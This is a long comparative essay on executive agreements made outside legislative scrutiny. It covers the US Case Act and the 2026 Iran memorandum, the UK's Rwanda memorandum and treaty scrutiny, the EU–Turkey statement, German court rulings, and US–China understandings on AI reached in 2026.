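One explanation is that asking for the Senate's consent takes time and political favors, so a president who asks probably means to keep the promise. If so, part of the advantage comes from the president's decision to seek consent, not from the Senate's vote. Statistical controls cannot fully correct for how presidents choose which agreements to send to the Senate. Most executive agreements rest on a statute, so the comparison provides little evidence about those that presidents make alone. It provides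 none about non-binding agreements, which were not in the official lists.

Senate consent does not guarantee that a commitment will last either. In 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve a treaty with the Soviet Union banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without another Senate vote, citing Russian violations.

### More than three thousand non-binding agreements

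Until 2023 nobody in the American government kept a full list of its non-binding agreements. Bradley and colleagues partly filled this gap with two databases, which together hold more than 3,000 agreements. One contains more than 800 joint statements and communiqués that leaders and ministers issued after meetings, mostly from the White House and State Department since the 1990s. The other contains formal non-binding agreements, which often look like treaties, with numbered articles and termination rules. The researchers found some of these formal agreements online and obtained others through freedom of information requests to 23 agencies and departments. They also sued three of the departments.

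Many of the joint statements are vague, but others contain specific pledges, including pledges to ask Congress for money. They also use language that the State Department advises against in non-binding documents because it can suggest a legal duty. The word "will" appears in 84 percent of them and "agreement" in 46 percent. Most of the formal agreements arrange technical cooperation between regulators, but some matter much more, such as the 2020 agreement with the Taliban to withdraw American troops from Afghanistan.

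The databases cannot show exactly how fast the use of non-binding deals has grown, because they leave out spoken promises and exchanges of letters without a shared text, and there is no complete record to compare them with. They do show that agencies routinely make such deals, and that the Iran deal was an unusually prominent example.

Governments sometimes disagree about whether an agreement between them is binding. In 2019 the State Department told a senator that a migration agreement with Mexico was binding, while Mexico apparently considered it non-binding. Bradley and colleagues also cite a study by Guillermo Garcia Sanchez, who used Mexican records to find 1,832 agreements made with American authorities between 2000 and 2021. Most were with states or cities, but more than 300 were with the federal government, and Congress had received only 67. Mexico apparently treated the agreements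 as binding, but American officials may have avoided reporting many of them by treating them as non-binding.

The researchers argued for more disclosure than Congress had required in 2022. They set out a broader definition of the agreements the law could cover, and recommended that countries develop common standards for handling them. They also considered the drawbacks, since a rule that covered every email between regulators would make the important promises hard to find among trivial ones.

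### What the executive must now disclose

Lawsuits by researchers revealed large numbers of late and unpublished agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*. Congress acted on some of the researchers' work in December 2022, when it amended the Case Act, its 1972 law against hidden executive agreements. The changes took effect in September 2023.

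The amended law covers what it calls a "qualifying non-binding instrument." According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a promise to a foreign government or organization qualifies if it is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either house's foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. The second route lets one member of the minority party obtain a text that the executive considers unimportant. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used it to ask about arrangements for detaining in El Salvador people whom the United States had removed. The administration included the text in its next monthly report.

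Officials use a State Department (2023) regulation to judge whether an instrument is significant. They must consider whether it matters to relations with another country, affects the rights of people in the United States, would require a change in the law, creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, or interests Congress or the public. These factors are sensible, but the officials who apply them work for the executive that made the promise.

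Each agency must send an agreement or instrument to the State Department within 15 days of concluding it. Every month, the department must give congressional leaders and the two committees the texts of everything concluded in the previous month. It must also list everything that took effect that month and send any text that has changed. Unlike the original Act, these rules give Congress a chance to object to an agreement after the executive signs it but before it takes effect. The department must publish the text within 120 days of the agreement or instrument taking effect, unless it is exempt, for example because it is classified.

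The department must also give "a detailed description of the legal authority" for each promise, citing the specific part of the Constitution, statute or treaty. If the department relies on the president's own constitutional powers, it must explain why they are enough. Congress wanted to know whether the executive was claiming to act under an old statute or on the president's powers alone.

For non-binding instruments, the requirement has produced almost no information. Through July 2026, the department gave the same explanation for every one it published, that the Constitution lets the president communicate with other governments and choose the form of diplomacy. A defender can say this is true, since making a promise without legal force requires no statute, but carrying out the promise may well depend on one, and members of Congress need to know which statute it is if they want to amend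 or repeal it.

The law requires officials to write down the substance of a binding oral agreement but not of a non-binding one, and courts may conclude that Congress intended the difference. An executive that wants to avoid disclosure therefore has a reason to make its promise both non-binding and unwritten.

The largest exemption covers non-binding instruments that rest on the powers of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Cato Institute (2026) reported that, in response to the researchers' lawsuit, the Pentagon had identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements. Some of them must need secrecy, but the law could have let the committees see those in confidence, as it does for classified binding agreements. Promises about troops and bases, which worried senators in the 1960s, would be among the easiest to keep from Congress today if officials worded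 them as non-binding.

### How well the executive complies

*International Commitments* (2026), a review that Congress ordered from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the 311 agreements and instruments that the State Department reported from October 2023 to March 2025. The department reported 221 on time and 90 late, and the late ones missed an average of 2.3 monthly reports. Congress learned of one agreement about five months after officials concluded it. GAO attributed the late reporting to slow agencies, postal delays and errors at the State Department, which did not track who was sending it documents late.

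Hollis (2026) reports in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that 88 of the 311 were non-binding. The State Department handled these better than the binding ones, according to GAO's figures. The publication figures in the table are estimates from a sample of 156 and count only documents that the law requires the department to publish.

| | Binding agreements | Non-binding instruments |
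|---|---|---|
| Reported late to Congress | 30% | 25% |
| Published by July 2025 | 77% | 100% |
| Published within 120 days | 38% | 78% |

The department published about 86 percent of both kinds combined, but only about 53 percent on time. The published texts were on four web pages without a common search tool, and by April 2026 a reader looking for one non-binding instrument and its legal basis might have had to open 54 files.

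These figures cover only the promises that agencies sent to the State Department. GAO did not look for others, and it excluded classified ones. The department could not be sure its list was complete because it did not ask agencies to confirm that they had sent everything. It also had not created the legally required channel for staff to report violations. A perfect publication rate for instruments means less if agencies can decide that a promise does not qualify as one.

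GAO made seven recommendations, and the department accepted five. The department thought it unreasonable to ask agencies to confirm their reports, and said it already had written procedures for publishing on time. Hollis, who once worked in the department's treaty office, supports GAO on both points. He observes that officials build careers by negotiating agreements but get little thanks for reporting them. He also thinks compliance worsened after the audit period.

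In the late 1980s and again from 2005 to 2007, Congress enforced the Case Act by denying funds for carrying out agreements that the executive had reported late. Courts may now provide another way to enforce it. The publisher of Lawfare, a website on national security law, sued the State Department for publishing agreements late or not at all, and on August 31, 2026, a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Judges often dismiss suits over foreign policy because the person suing has suffered no particular harm, but this judge held that being denied a text that the government must publish by law is sufficient harm.

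### The 2026 Iran memorandum

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on June 17, 2026, to end a war that had begun in February. According to the text published in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), both countries promised not to start another war against each other. Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons and agreed to leave its nuclear program unchanged during further talks. The United States promised to lift its naval blockade and to waive sanctions on Iranian oil immediately.

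Senators of both parties had already said that Congress must review the agreement, as Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026) reported. The 2015 review act, which has no expiry date, appeared to require a 30-day wait before the president could ease any statutory sanctions. The administration sent Congress the three-page text on June 18 and eased the oil sanctions on June 22.

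Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, concluded in *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (International Law and Security Forum) that this appeared to break the law. The administration had also not sent Congress the required assessment of how it would verify Iran's compliance or the president's certification. Vice President J. D. Vance said the deal included "gentlemen's agreements," some only spoken. The review act covers side agreements of any kind, so Congress should have received those too. The Justice Department had apparently advised that at least part of the act did not apply, but the administration did not release the opinion.

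In Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*, Jack Goldsmith considered three arguments the administration might make. The first was that the memorandum only postponed a nuclear agreement, but Iran had promised to leave its program unchanged in the meantime. The second, which Goldsmith thought might be the best, was that Congress had only the 2015 deal in mind, although the act refers to any agreement about Iran's nuclear program. The third was that the wait interfered with the president's power over diplomacy, but Goldsmith found no Supreme Court decision that lets a president ignore conditions that Congress placed on a power it granted.

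He still expected the president to go ahead, because neither Congress nor the courts were likely to stop him. Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto, and courts would probably find that members had no right to sue. The act relies on the executive to start the review. If the executive decides that the act does not apply, Congress needs the same two-thirds majorities that it would need to disapprove the agreement.

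An essay on Just Security raised a serious objection to the delay of about 35 days, including time to send the documents, warning that it threatened badly needed diplomacy. Iran might not have waited for the relief it was promised while a ceasefire was at risk, and few foreign-policy goals are more urgent than stopping a war. But the act lets Congress end the wait early by approving the agreement. The administration could have asked Congress to do so, and could have published its legal reasoning when it decided not to wait.

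The memorandum was meant to lead to peace talks within 60 days. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reported that it expired on August 17 with no talks held and no extension announced by either side. The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* relayed a Saudi television report that the two sides had agreed to extend the ceasefire. If so, citizens of both countries learned of the ceasefire extension from foreign television.

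### Do Americans mind when presidents act alone?

Posner and Vermeule argued that public opinion restrains presidents better than law does. This requires voters to care how a president acts as well as what the president achieves. Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski tested whether they do in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018). In three survey experiments with national samples, they described a policy that a president achieved either alone or through a law passed by Congress. People reacted more negatively when the president acted alone. The effect was largest among those who supported the president's goals, perhaps because opponents disliked the policy however it came about.

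In *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017), Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner reported five survey experiments on unilateral presidential action. Americans mostly judged it by whether they agreed with the policy and belonged to the president's party, rather than instinctively rejecting it as a threat to checks and balances. They concluded that public opinion can still restrain a president, but only if politicians persuade people to object.

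Both findings could be true. People may prefer a law to an order when comparing the two in a survey, but still forgive an order from a president they voted for. Partisan reactions to the Iran agreements would fit that pattern, since the review act passed when Republicans distrusted a Democratic president, and a Republican president later declined to follow it.

Neither study settles what voters want for international agreements. A more direct test would describe the same agreement to every participant and vary only whether Congress had approved it, rejected it or never voted. It should also include a version in which insisting on a vote would mean no agreement. In 2015 Obama could not have found 67 senators for the Iran deal, so a voter who preferred a treaty would in practice have been choosing no deal.

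## 2010–2026: prime ministers, parliaments and agreements outside treaty scrutiny

Obama kept the Iran deal away from the Senate because he would have lost the vote. A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons would usually win such a vote, yet since the 1920s British governments have resisted putting every treaty to a vote. They have also made important agreements in forms that Parliament has no fixed procedure for examining.

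### How Britain agrees to a treaty

British ministers negotiate, sign and ratify treaties under the royal prerogative. They can do this without a vote because Britain has a "dualist" constitution, in which a treaty binds the country under international law but does not change anyone's legal rights at home until Parliament passes a statute.

The Supreme Court ruled on the limits of this arrangement in *Miller* (2017). After the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, Prime Minister Theresa May planned to give the EU formal notice under the prerogative. Gina Miller, a businesswoman, argued that only Parliament could authorize this, and the court agreed by eight votes to three. The majority reasoned that ministers are free to make and end treaties only because treaties do not change domestic law. They considered EU membership different because a 1972 statute had made EU law part of British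 law, so leaving would take away rights that people could enforce in court. The dissenting judges thought the statute gave effect to EU law only for as long as Britain remained a member. Parliament authorized the notice in a short act that March, and the prime minister then gave it.

*Miller* protects Parliament's power over domestic law, but it gives members no say over a treaty that leaves domestic law unchanged. Their say over such treaties comes from the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, which made part of the Ponsonby rule law. Before ratifying a treaty, a minister must lay it before both houses for 21 sitting days, and the government may ratify if neither house votes against it in that time. If only the unelected House of Lords objects, a minister can override it by publishing a statement of reasons. If the Commons objects, the statement starts another 21 sitting days,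 as UK Parliament's *Treaty* explains, and the Commons can object again, so in principle it could block a treaty indefinitely. In exceptional cases a minister may ratify without this procedure, but must still lay the treaty before Parliament with an explanation, either beforehand or as soon as practicable afterwards.

The act does not require a vote, and the Commons has never used its power to object. That power is hard to use because the government controls most of the Commons timetable. In 2025 ministers signed a treaty giving Mauritius sovereignty over the Chagos Islands, where Britain and the United States have a military base. The opposition asked for a Commons debate, and the government refused. In a Lords debate printed in Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), Lord Callanan, a Conservative, said this refusal broke Ponsonby's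 promise to find time for a debate when another party formally asked. He asked the Foreign Office minister, Baroness Chapman, whether the government still considered itself bound by the rule. She answered only that she did not know why the debate had not taken place.

### The Rwanda memorandum

On April 14, 2022, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced that Britain would send some asylum seekers to Rwanda. The plan covered people who had entered illegally since the start of that year, many of them by small boat across the English Channel. Rwanda would decide their asylum claims, and successful applicants would stay there. Johnson set no limit on the numbers and spoke of tens of thousands of people.

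The two governments had written the deal as a memorandum of understanding, which stated that it was not binding in international law and gave no rights to any individual. Neither government could take a disagreement about it to an outside body. The memorandum took effect on signature, and because it was not a treaty, the 21-day procedure did not apply.

The House of Lords International Agreements Committee, which examines treaties, objected in *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Rwanda* (2022) that Parliament had had no chance to consider the cost, the legal basis or whether the policy would work. It also called the promises about the treatment of asylum seekers unenforceable. The committee wanted governments to use treaties for agreements that raise fundamental questions about individual rights. Where that was impossible, it wanted them to give Parliament the memorandum at least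 21 sitting days before it took effect, and to arrange a debate if members asked for one.

A memorandum has reasonable uses. Foreign Office guidance recommends one for matters such as technical details that change often or classified defense matters, and a government starting an untried asylum scheme might want one so that it can adjust the scheme quickly. But the committee found that the Rwanda deal did not seem to fit the guidance, and the government sent no evidence to explain why it chose a memorandum. Lord Lansley, a Conservative who had served on the committee, said in Hansard's *Rwanda* (2023) that ministers had deliberately put the deal outside the 2010 act.

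The committee's complaint about scrutiny is stronger than its complaint about enforcement. An asylum seeker cannot normally sue under a treaty either, because British courts do not enforce treaties unless Parliament has made them part of domestic law. A treaty would have let Britain bring a claim if Rwanda mistreated the people it received, but Britain would have had little reason to publicise the failure of its own policy.

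### The Supreme Court and the replacement treaty

In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled the policy unlawful in *R (on the application of AAA (Syria) and others)*, because there was a real risk that Rwanda would wrongly reject asylum claims and return people to countries where they faced persecution or torture. The court relied heavily on evidence from the United Nations refugee agency about Rwanda's asylum system. It also noted that Rwanda had broken a similar promise to Israel under an agreement that ran from 2013 to 2018. The judges accepted that Rwanda had made its promises to Britain in good faith, but they had to consider what was likely to happen in practice.

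The courts therefore reviewed a deal that had escaped parliamentary scrutiny, because carrying it out meant removing people from Britain, and Parliament had already passed laws limiting how ministers could do that, including the Human Rights Act 1998. A memorandum that required nothing of anyone in Britain would probably have avoided scrutiny by both Parliament and the courts.

The government responded in December 2023 with a binding treaty. Rwanda promised not to send the people it received to any country except Britain, and agreed to a new appeals body that would include foreign judges. This time the 21-day procedure applied. The Lords committee reported in January that the treaty improved the protections on paper, but that Rwanda still had to pass a new asylum law, appoint the judges and train its officials, among other steps. EIN's *Rwanda bill voted through Commons and heads to Lords*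 quotes the committee's conclusion that the treaty was "unlikely to change the position in Rwanda in the short to medium term."

On January 22, 2024, the Lords voted by 214 to 171 that the government should not ratify the treaty until its protections were fully in place. Hansard's *Asylum* (2024) gives the reason, that ministers were also asking Parliament to judge, on the basis of the treaty, whether Rwanda was safe. Five days earlier, the Commons had voted by 320 to 276 to pass the government's bill declaring Rwanda safe. The Commons never voted on the treaty itself, so the only parliamentary vote on it took place in the unelected Lords.

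The bill became law on April 25, and the same day the government overrode the Lords with a statement of reasons and ratified the treaty. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the UK-Rwanda Partnership* (2024), the home secretary said that the necessary measures were now ready and that Rwanda had changed its asylum law. The Lords' vote may have encouraged some of this work, but it is hard to tell because the government was waiting for its own bill during the same three months.

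| | Memorandum, 2022 | Treaty, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Force in international law | None | Binding |
| Time for Parliament to object before it took effect | None | 21 sitting days |
| If the Lords objected | No procedure | Ministers had to publish reasons before ratifying |
| If the Commons objected | No procedure | It could delay ratification repeatedly |
| If the two governments disagreed | They had to settle it themselves | Either could go to arbitration |

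The change of form gave Parliament time, information and a published answer to the Lords' objection, but ministers still did not need the approval of either house.

It also made the promise harder to drop. Labour won the July 2024 general election and ended the scheme, under which only four people, all volunteers, had gone to Rwanda. In November 2025 Rwanda took Britain to arbitration, claiming two £50 million payments. Britain replied that a newly elected government had decided not to continue, and that Rwanda had agreed in November 2024 to forgo further payments, according to JURIST's *International court unanimously rules in favor of UK in Rwanda asylum dispute* (2026). The tribunal rejected Rwanda's claims in May 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain not liable for £100 million Rwanda payment* (2026) adds that one arbitrator dissented over what the two governments had told each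 other in 2024.

Without that exchange, British taxpayers might still have had to pay the £100 million despite the election. Under the memorandum alone, Rwanda could not have gone to arbitration. A treaty therefore gives a legislature more reason to insist on a vote before ratification, since voters may still have to pay for a government's promises after they replace it.

### The EU–Turkey statement

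In March 2016 the leaders of the EU's 28 member states met the Turkish prime minister in Brussels. About a million people had crossed the sea to Europe the year before, most of them from Turkey to the Greek islands. Turkey agreed to take back migrants who made the crossing from then on. For each Syrian it took back, EU countries would accept another Syrian directly from Turkey. Turkey was also to receive up to €6 billion to support refugees there, along with faster progress toward visa-free travel for its citizens. The agreement appeared on March 18 as a press release on the European Council's website. (The European Council is the EU institution in which national leaders meet.)

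The press release said that "the EU and Turkey" had made the decisions. An EU treaty on asylum and migration would very probably have needed the European Parliament's consent. When two Pakistanis and an Afghan challenged the agreement before the EU's General Court, the European Council told the judges that the press release had used simplified wording for the general public.

In February 2017 the General Court accepted that the leaders had met Turkey as heads of their own governments. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court reasoned that no EU institution had decided to make an agreement with Turkey, so it had no act of an EU institution to review. It did not decide whether the statement was legally binding. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed an appeal in 2018 because the applicants had not set out their arguments clearly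 enough, so it never ruled on who had made the agreement.

If the General Court was right, each of the 28 national governments was answerable to its own parliament for the deal. A German who disliked it could vote against Angela Merkel, who had done much to negotiate it. But no single parliament could reject or amend the deal as a whole, and national parliaments generally had no treaty to approve. Any leader could also say the other 27 had insisted on the terms. Scharpf's complaint that voters cannot tell whom to blame applies here, even though every government had agreed.

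EU institutions helped carry out the agreement, although legally they had not made it. The European Commission published regular progress reports, and part of the money came from the EU budget, which gave the European Parliament some influence. Asylum seekers could challenge their own removal in Greek courts. These were useful checks on parts of the deal, but nobody had both the authority to change it and a duty to defend it before a parliament representing everyone it affected.

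The leaders had good reason to act quickly, because thousands of people a week were making a crossing on which hundreds had drowned that winter. They also published the terms the same day. But the arrangement continued for years, so they could have submitted it to the European Parliament or their own parliaments after the emergency had eased.

### Germany's protected sphere for the executive

Germany's constitution gives its parliament, the Bundestag, more control over treaties than the British Parliament has. A treaty that regulates the country's political relations or concerns matters of federal legislation needs approval by statute. Opposition parties have twice asked the Federal Constitutional Court to extend this requirement to commitments that were not new treaties, and lost both times.

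The earlier case, decided in December 1984, concerned American nuclear missiles. The German government had agreed to let the United States station Pershing II and cruise missiles in Germany as part of a NATO plan to counter new Soviet missiles. The Bundestag had supported this in 1983, but only by resolution. Green Party members argued that such a grave decision needed a statute.

The court ruled against them, with one judge dissenting. It treated the government's consent as a step under existing alliance treaties, which the Bundestag had approved in the 1950s, and declined to read the treaty clause as covering every important act of foreign policy. The judges reasoned that the constitution gives the government its own democratic legitimacy and does not require parliament to make every fundamental decision. They reasoned that power should go to the body whose organization and procedures best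 equip it to decide well, which in foreign affairs is usually the government. The Bundestag could still question ministers, debate their policy, refuse them money or elect a new chancellor.

In 2001 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the Strategic Concept that NATO leaders had adopted at their 1999 summit in Washington. The original treaty was about defending members against attack, whereas the new document also described crisis operations beyond their territory. The Party of Democratic Socialism argued that the leaders had in effect amended the treaty without the Bundestag. The judges found that the leaders had not meant to create new legal duties, so the government did not need a statute approving the document. But they held that a government may help develop an alliance only within the program that the Bundestag approved when it consented to the treaty, and may not turn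 the alliance away from keeping the peace.

This is a serious defense of executive discretion because it explains why a government's authority can be democratic without a separate vote. It resembles Locke's view that foreign policy needs judgment, but adds an elected parliament that can replace the people exercising it. But a series of small steps, none of them a treaty, can take an alliance far from what legislators approved. A court can strike down an obvious departure but will struggle to identify which small step went too far.

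German governments also have less freedom than these two rulings suggest. In 1994 the same court held that sending armed forces into action abroad needs the Bundestag's approval. The government can therefore agree to an alliance strategy alone, but it needs a Bundestag vote to send troops to carry it out. The court's reasoning would have less support in Britain, where the law requires no parliamentary vote to approve a treaty or to go to war.

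### Does confidence in the government count as consent?

The best argument for the British system is that the Commons can remove the government, so members who keep a prime minister in office accept responsibility for what the prime minister does abroad. A separate vote on each treaty would then add delay but little authority, since the same majority would nearly always approve. Lord Callanan argued in the 2026 debate that elected ministers should be able to lead on the world stage, and Chapman said that the present law lets Britain speak with one voice and act quickly.

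Two Commons votes in January 2019 are strong evidence against the idea that confidence in a government implies approval of its treaties. A 2018 law required the Commons to approve the terms on which Britain left the EU. On January 15 members rejected May's agreement by 432 votes to 202. The next day they voted by 325 to 306 to keep her government in office. The 118 Conservatives who had opposed the agreement all supported her in the second vote. They wanted a Conservative government but not that treaty. If members had been able to vote only on confidence, these Conservatives would have been counted as consenting to the agreement.

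Baroness Lawlor, a Conservative member of the committee, drew the opposite lesson from Brexit, arguing that the 2019 election let voters decide between the government and a Parliament that was out of touch with them. The Conservatives won clearly, though with about 44 percent of the vote, and Parliament then approved a revised agreement. But an election on a single treaty is very rare, and nobody could have held one on the Rwanda memorandum before it took effect.

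Lord Lilley, another Conservative, blamed Parliament for weakening Britain's position by passing a law in September 2019 that stopped the government from threatening to leave without a deal. That is a reasonable objection to legislators directing a negotiation, but it does not apply to the January vote, in which members judged a finished text. Lord Norton, a Conservative and a scholar of Parliament, made the same distinction, saying that ministers should negotiate treaties and Parliament should approve them.

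Supporters of a vote also claimed it would help British negotiators. Lord Kerr, a former diplomat, said they would be more powerful if other governments no longer saw ratification as a foregone conclusion. This is Putnam's argument about the bargaining value of a legislature that might refuse. But Chapman thought a compulsory vote would limit the government's flexibility. Neither Kerr nor Chapman offered evidence, and both could be right, since a government that can promise less may get better terms in some talks and no agreement in others.

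Confidence provides some consent when members know about a commitment and have time to react. The Rwanda scheme was public from the day after the governments signed the memorandum, and the Commons later voted for the bill that supported the treaty. Its supporters can fairly say that the elected house accepted the policy. The argument is much weaker for a promise that members have not seen. Confidence also does not show that members accepted a particular deal's terms when they could refuse only by bringing down a government they otherwise supported.

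### Reform proposals in 2025 and 2026

Two parliamentary committees have called for a compulsory vote on treaties. 6 Pump Court's *Jill Barrett's witness evidence cited* (2024) reports that in January 2024 the Commons committee on constitutional affairs said Parliament should have the chance to expressly approve all treaties before they bind the country. In September 2025 the Lords committee recommended requiring consent only for significant treaties, including trade agreements, because most treaties Parliament receives are routine.

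Its chair, Lord Goldsmith (2025), argued in *Treaty scrutiny* that Parliament cannot rely on its power over implementing laws, because many treaties need no new law, and when one does, ministers have already settled the policy. Lord Kerr pointed out that scrutiny had been stronger before Brexit, when a parliamentary committee could question ministers before they voted in Brussels on an EU treaty, and British members of the European Parliament could vote on the result.

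Ministers and their critics chose different countries for comparison. The Lords committee heard evidence, reported by PoliticsHome, that 148 countries have constitutions requiring parliamentary approval of some or all treaties. Chapman compared Britain with similar parliamentary systems and said its Parliament gets as long to consider treaties as Canada's and longer than Australia's or New Zealand's. The figure of 148 shows that compulsory votes are workable, but it counts constitutional rules and includes countries whose parliaments rarely refuse anything.

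Lord Lilley thought both sides were looking at the wrong stage, because members cannot change a treaty after ministers have signed it. He wanted Parliament to debate the government's aims before talks began. The EU often publishes its instructions to negotiators, and he said he knew more about its aims in current talks with Britain than about his own government's. Goldsmith agreed that such debates would be useful. The government already gives the committee information during negotiations on free trade agreements and usually three or four months to examine the text, so it could do the same for other important treaties without a new law.

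The government replied in December 2025 that it saw no strong case for fundamental reform, and in the March 2026 debate Chapman said it would not legislate. It has agreed to warn the committee earlier about coming treaties and to improve their explanatory notes. The committee had also asked for one extension of 21 sitting days whenever it gave good reasons, unless the government could show the delay was unworkable. In a letter to the committee, Chapman (2026) refused to presume in favor of an extension but promised that the government would explain any refusal.

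These changes will help members examine treaties but not memoranda. Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat, complained that an agreement with the United States on drug policy had received no scrutiny because it fell outside the 2010 act, despite its large consequences for the National Health Service. Goldsmith made a similar point about understandings with Washington on tariffs. The committee wanted a central register of significant non-binding agreements, with the texts sent to Parliament. American law has required something similar since 2023.

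Chapman answered that such agreements mostly express shared values and contain no new policy, although she accepted that some have important content. When Lord Johnson, the committee's new chair, asked how many there were, she said that finding out might take too long. She did not know how many she herself had signed in almost two years as a minister. Her letter that May did not mention them.

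## 2023–2026: what leaders have promised one another about AI risk

Baroness Chapman's claim that non-binding agreements mostly express shared values fits the Bletchley Declaration fairly well. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government published it on November 1, 2023, during an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it, as did the European Union. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," and resolved to study the risks together and meet again.

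The declaration has no numbered articles and no procedure for leaving. It accepts that countries may regulate AI differently, so no government had to change a law because of it. No legislature had to approve it, and in Britain the 21-day procedure for treaties did not apply. The lack of a legislative vote is hard to object to, since the text required almost nothing of anyone and Scharpf argued that the need for legitimation grows with the interests at stake. Governments also published the declaration the day they agreed to it. Leaving the process was also easy. The United States and Britain declined to join the closing statement of a later summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025.

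### A treaty that waits for ratification

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organization separate from the EU, chose a treaty instead. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on September 5, 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. Governments that ratify it must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to ban some uses. For private companies, governments can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks by other means.

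Signing the Council of Europe's AI convention does not bind a country to carry it out. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and in September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. British ministers must submit it to Parliament before they can ratify it, and the EU needs the European Parliament's consent. The Biden administration signed it for the United States but left office without ratifying it.

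The Bletchley summit produced a public joint statement within a day, but it imposed no duties. The convention does contain real duties, and legislators have time to reject it, but a year later those duties still applied to nobody. An executive that thinks AI risk is urgent could fairly cite that delay as a reason to act alone. However, the convention deliberately excludes national defense, so even full ratification would not cover the subject on which Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in November 2026.

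### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Fudan University traces the two governments' official talks on AI to November 2023, when Biden and Xi met in San Francisco and agreed to start a dialogue. The first round took place in May 2024.

Some accounts of the Beijing summit describe a substantial deal. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported, without naming a source, that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Trump was vaguer, telling reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails," according to Briefs.co's *Trump Says He And Xi Talked AI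 Guardrails. Nothing Got Signed* (2026).

The official documents do not support the stronger accounts of what the United States and China promised each other about AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef plants and poultry imports, but not AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) lists fields in which the two countries would have more exchanges, from military relations to tourism, but AI is not among them.

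Four days later a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, noted that this confirmed earlier remarks by Bessent. Both governments therefore acknowledged an agreement to talk. They probably agreed to nothing more on AI, since officials would have had little reason to leave a signed AI safety pact off a list that included lesser matters such as poultry.

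Specialists also treated the protocol as unfinished. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society called it a discussion "worth watching." She thought the limited release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with formidable hacking abilities, had given Beijing a real interest in such a discussion. Chinese officials worried that American companies could build such tools and deny China access while Chinese networks remained exposed.

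### Washington, September 2026

On September 20, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion. By the end of that week's summit in Washington, the two governments had agreed to set up an incident channel and hold a regular dialogue on AI.

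The United States and China announced their AI dialogue in separate statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026," while China's State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish it and would meet "in November." Such small differences are normal when each side drafts its own account.

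The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's State Council kept using "AI." Either Xi accepted a term that his officials then ignored, or the White House overstated what he had accepted. The word itself is unimportant, but the same doubt about what a leader had agreed to would matter in a promise about weapons.

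The governments agreed to set up a channel, but neither statement commits them to use it or to warn each other of anything. If an American model escaped its developer's control, Washington could withhold this from Beijing without breaking any published commitment. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

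Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York in November. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue would let the two governments compare ways of testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents. It involved no commitment to slow AI development. These aims are sensible, but they come from a speech by one official from one of the two governments.

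Wu reported that the two sides had also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on a related subject, crisis communications between their armed forces. They may sign it at the September summit. Congress may not receive it, because of the exemption for non-binding military instruments.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, and he called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, published by AsiaOne, 2026).

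Bessent described the understanding in three ways that do not quite match. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions." Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

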